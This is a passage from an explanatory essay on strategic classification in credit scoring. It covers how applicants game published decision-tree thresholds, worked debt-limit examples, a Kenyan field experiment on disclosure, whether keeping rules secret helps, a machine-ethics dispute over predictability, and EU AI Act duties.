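Approval gives the applicant a payoff 2 higher than refusal does, so she changes her feature values only if the cheapest way to get approved costs less than 2. The bank can predict this and choose its rule accordingly.

Suppose 1,000 applicants all earn at least 40 thousand, so that only the debt limit matters. Their debt ratios are evenly spread from 0 to 100, and they repay exactly when their original ratio is below 35. Approval raises an applicant's payoff by 2, and each point they take off their ratio by arranging higher credit limits reduces it by 0.2. Applicants would therefore lower their ratio by up to 10 points to be approved.

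| Published limit | Who games | Good borrowers refused | Bad borrowers approved | Good borrowers who pay to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 | everyone who gains by it | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 25 | everyone who gains by it | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 25 | nobody | 100 | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of 35, everyone whose original ratio is below 45 gets a loan. If the bank lowers the limit to 25, only people who started below 35 find it worthwhile to reach it, and every decision is correct again. But good borrowers with ratios from 25 to 35 now have to game the rule to get loans they deserve. On average they lose 1 by doing this, half of what the approval is worth to them.

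Choosing the stricter limit also requires a correct guess about how many applicants will game. If only 30% are willing to, the limit of 35 produces 30 errors and the limit of 25 produces 70. In this example the stricter limit is better only if more than half of the applicants would game. Hardt and colleagues had more encouraging results with review spam on Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of the costs was inaccurate.

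Gaming the rule can also be harder for some people than for others, in ways that the bank can't see. If some good borrowers have no way to raise their credit limits, the stricter rule refuses them, while a well-advised bad borrower may still qualify. But Björkegren and colleagues note that gaming can improve predictions when it is easier for the people a lender wants to approve.

#### More than one feature

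With several features, the difficulty of finding the best rule depends on the costs. Hardt and colleagues call a cost function separable if it has the form

c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)),

where c₁ depends only on where the applicant starts and c₂ only on where she ends up. Going from 50 books to 100, for example, costs the price of 50 books. Under such costs, every applicant who games aims for the same target, the approved input with the lowest c₂. Whether she can afford it depends only on her c₁. So whatever rule the bank publishes, the people who end up approved are those with c₁ above some cut-off, and the bank only has to choose the cut-off. Hardt and colleagues prove that an algorithm can learn a nearly optimal rule efficiently in this case.

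For general costs, even getting close to the best possible accuracy is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) strengthens this result to cover local optima, which are rules that no small change would improve. No algorithm can always find one in polynomial time unless P = PLS, which would mean that every problem in a large class of local search problems can be solved quickly. These are worst-case results, and they may not apply to a bank whose applicants can easily change only one or two features.

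#### Publishing part of the rule

A bank could also reveal that its debt limit is 25, 30 or 35 without saying which. If applicants think the three are equally likely, someone with a ratio above 35 who gets just below it expects only a one-in-three chance of approval. That chance is worth two-thirds of a point of payoff, enough to justify lowering the ratio by about 3 points instead of 10. If the true limit is 35, about 33 bad borrowers get loans instead of 100. But some applicants with ratios from 30 to 35, who would have got the loan anyway, now pay to lower their ratios.

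*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that choosing which candidate rules to reveal is NP-hard when applicants can have any prior beliefs, even if every candidate is a single threshold on one feature. With only three candidates, the bank can try every combination.

### A field experiment in Kenya

The best direct evidence of how much harm disclosure does comes from Björkegren and colleagues' experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built a smartphone app that records how people use their phones and pays them based on the data, imitating "digital credit" apps that use phone records to decide how much to lend.

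The researchers first showed that ordinary phone use could predict characteristics such as income and intelligence. They then paid randomly chosen participants to change particular behaviours, such as making more calls in a week, to estimate how hard each was to change. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. Complex measures, such as variation in call length, were harder to change than simple averages.

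Researchers offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10) if an app classified them as, for example, a high earner, and varied how much they told participants about the rule it used. Disclosure reduced the predictive performance of standard rules by 23% on average. For rules designed to account for the costs of manipulation, the researchers estimated the loss at about 8%.

Such rules rely less on behaviours that are easy to change, so they fit the original data slightly worse but perform better once people respond. GROOT, the robust training method described earlier, also accounts for how far people can change each feature, but the bank has to supply those limits. The Kenyan experiment shows one way to measure them. Björkegren and colleagues say their model can also put an upper limit on how much disclosing a rule would reduce its performance, before anyone publishes it.

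It is hard to know how far these percentages apply to decision trees, because the rules in the experiment were linear. In a linear rule, one more text changes everyone's score by the same amount, so everyone has some reason to send more. In a tree, a small change does nothing for people far from a threshold, but it can get people close to one the whole loan, and they know exactly when to stop. The harm from publishing a tree therefore depends heavily on how many people are close to a threshold.

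The experiment also measured only changes that brought no real improvement, since sending more texts doesn't raise anyone's income. A bank might lose less if applicants respond to its published rules by paying off debt. But a loan is usually worth more than $10, so applicants may try harder than the participants did.

The finding about complex measures creates a problem for readable trees. A bank could make its tree harder to game by testing how much an applicant's spending varies from month to month instead of how much she spends on average, but that test would be harder for applicants to understand.

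### How much secrecy protects

Björkegren and colleagues say that companies usually keep their rules secret and retrain their models regularly to catch up with whatever people have learned. In the researchers' simulations, retraining could perform poorly and settle slowly or not at all.

The debt example shows why. With the limit at 35, the 100 bad borrowers who game all report ratios just below 35. When the bank retrains, it lowers the limit to just below that cluster, perhaps to 34.9. The next applicants gather just below that, and the bank lowers the limit again. This continues until the limit reaches about 30, where half of the people in the cluster are good borrowers and lowering it further no longer reduces errors in the recorded data. The bank still approves 50 bad borrowers and never reaches the limit of 25 that would have stopped them.

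People also game rules that nobody has published. Björkegren and colleagues report that manipulation became common among digital borrowers as they learned which behaviours raise their credit limits. They also cite a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport ownership by 16% in a follow-up survey, presumably because they thought looking poorer would help them. Publishing a rule can still make manipulation worse. After local officials in Colombia learned the rule for a benefits programme, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget.

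Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy does not reliably prevent gaming, since information can leak and outsiders can often learn a classifier from its decisions. The attacks on single trees covered earlier support this argument, because an attacker who saw only a tree's outputs could flip its decision with input changes just 8% to 14% larger than the smallest possible.

But those attacks had no limit on the number of inputs. If the bank allowed seven applications and didn't check the figures, someone could find its debt limit to within a point by halving the range each time. The bank could prevent this by verifying debts and accepting one application a year from each person, but applicants could still share their results. If 200 people with incomes of at least 40 thousand and evenly spread debt ratios posted their ratios and results online, the gap between the highest approved ratio and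 the lowest refused ratio would typically be about one point.

A bank that gives refused applicants useful advice also reveals its thresholds one at a time. It could refuse to explain its decisions, but Björkegren and colleagues note that the EU's data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems.

Secrecy does delay gaming, as the drop in performance after disclosure in Kenya suggests. It probably works best when the rule is complicated, applications are few and people can't easily share results. A small loan tree used by thousands of people isn't complicated, and applicants can probably share results easily. Keeping its thresholds secret may mainly disadvantage applicants who don't have an adviser or a friend who has already worked them out.

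### The dispute in machine ethics

Bostrom and Yudkowsky favour algorithms that people can inspect and that are predictable to those they govern. Predictability lets an honest applicant plan, for example by paying off debt before she applies, but it also helps a dishonest applicant work out how to game the rules.

Christopher Santos-Lang has defended neural networks and genetic algorithms, which evolve solutions by random variation and selection, against this preference for decision trees. He argues that society's norms must be free to change, and that humans are less vulnerable than machines to criminal hackers partly because they are not fully transparent and predictable. He has since written that readers misunderstood the positive part of one of his early papers on how AI could be responsible, and that his paper *The Method of Convergent Realism* expresses it better.

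Santos-Lang also makes a separate argument for diversity among decision-makers. In *Our Responsibility to Manage Evaluative Diversity*, he compares ways of making decisions to blood types. A population with several blood types survives more kinds of plague because each type resists different diseases, and he suggests that a society with several kinds of decision-maker may likewise cope with more kinds of problem. One of his four kinds, the "institutional" machine, applies predefined rules and gives exact, predictable results, as a finished decision tree does. *Moral ecology approaches to machine ethics* also favours spreading different approaches across individuals instead of combining them within each one.

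Uniformity does help attackers, so that part of the argument about hackers is right. If a bank uses the same tree in every branch, a trick that works in one branch works in all of them, whereas a trick that fools one loan officer may not fool another. But a bank that uses the same neural network in every branch has the same problem, even though nobody can read the network, so this isn't a reason to prefer neural networks. Different kinds of model can also share weaknesses. Most of the images that Papernot and colleagues altered to fool a logistic regression model also fooled their decision tree.

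Whether using different models prevents gaming also depends on how their decisions are combined. Suppose three lenders use different models and Hana's higher credit limit fools only one of them. If she can apply to all three, the diversity helps her, because she needs only one approval. If all three have to agree, her trick fails. The blood-type analogy doesn't capture this difference, because a population survives a plague if enough of its members do, but a lender loses money on each bad loan.

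A bank can make its decisions less predictable while keeping its rules readable. It could publish three trees with debt limits of 25, 30 and 35, and choose one at random for each applicant. Applicants would have the same incentives as in the earlier example, where they didn't know which limit applied, so they would game less even though every rule was public. But two identical applicants could get different decisions, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky's demand for predictability is meant to prevent. Santos-Lang's argument therefore counts against predictability much more than against transparency.

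### Two duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets separate transparency and robustness requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, so a readable decision tree can help meet the first requirement and still fail the second. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it properly. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes.

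Article 13 is about informing the bank, so a software company could comply by explaining the tree to the bank without publishing any thresholds. An applicant who submits false figures to exploit a weakness in the tree seems close to the attacker described in Article 15, but one who truthfully reports a higher credit limit does not.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.
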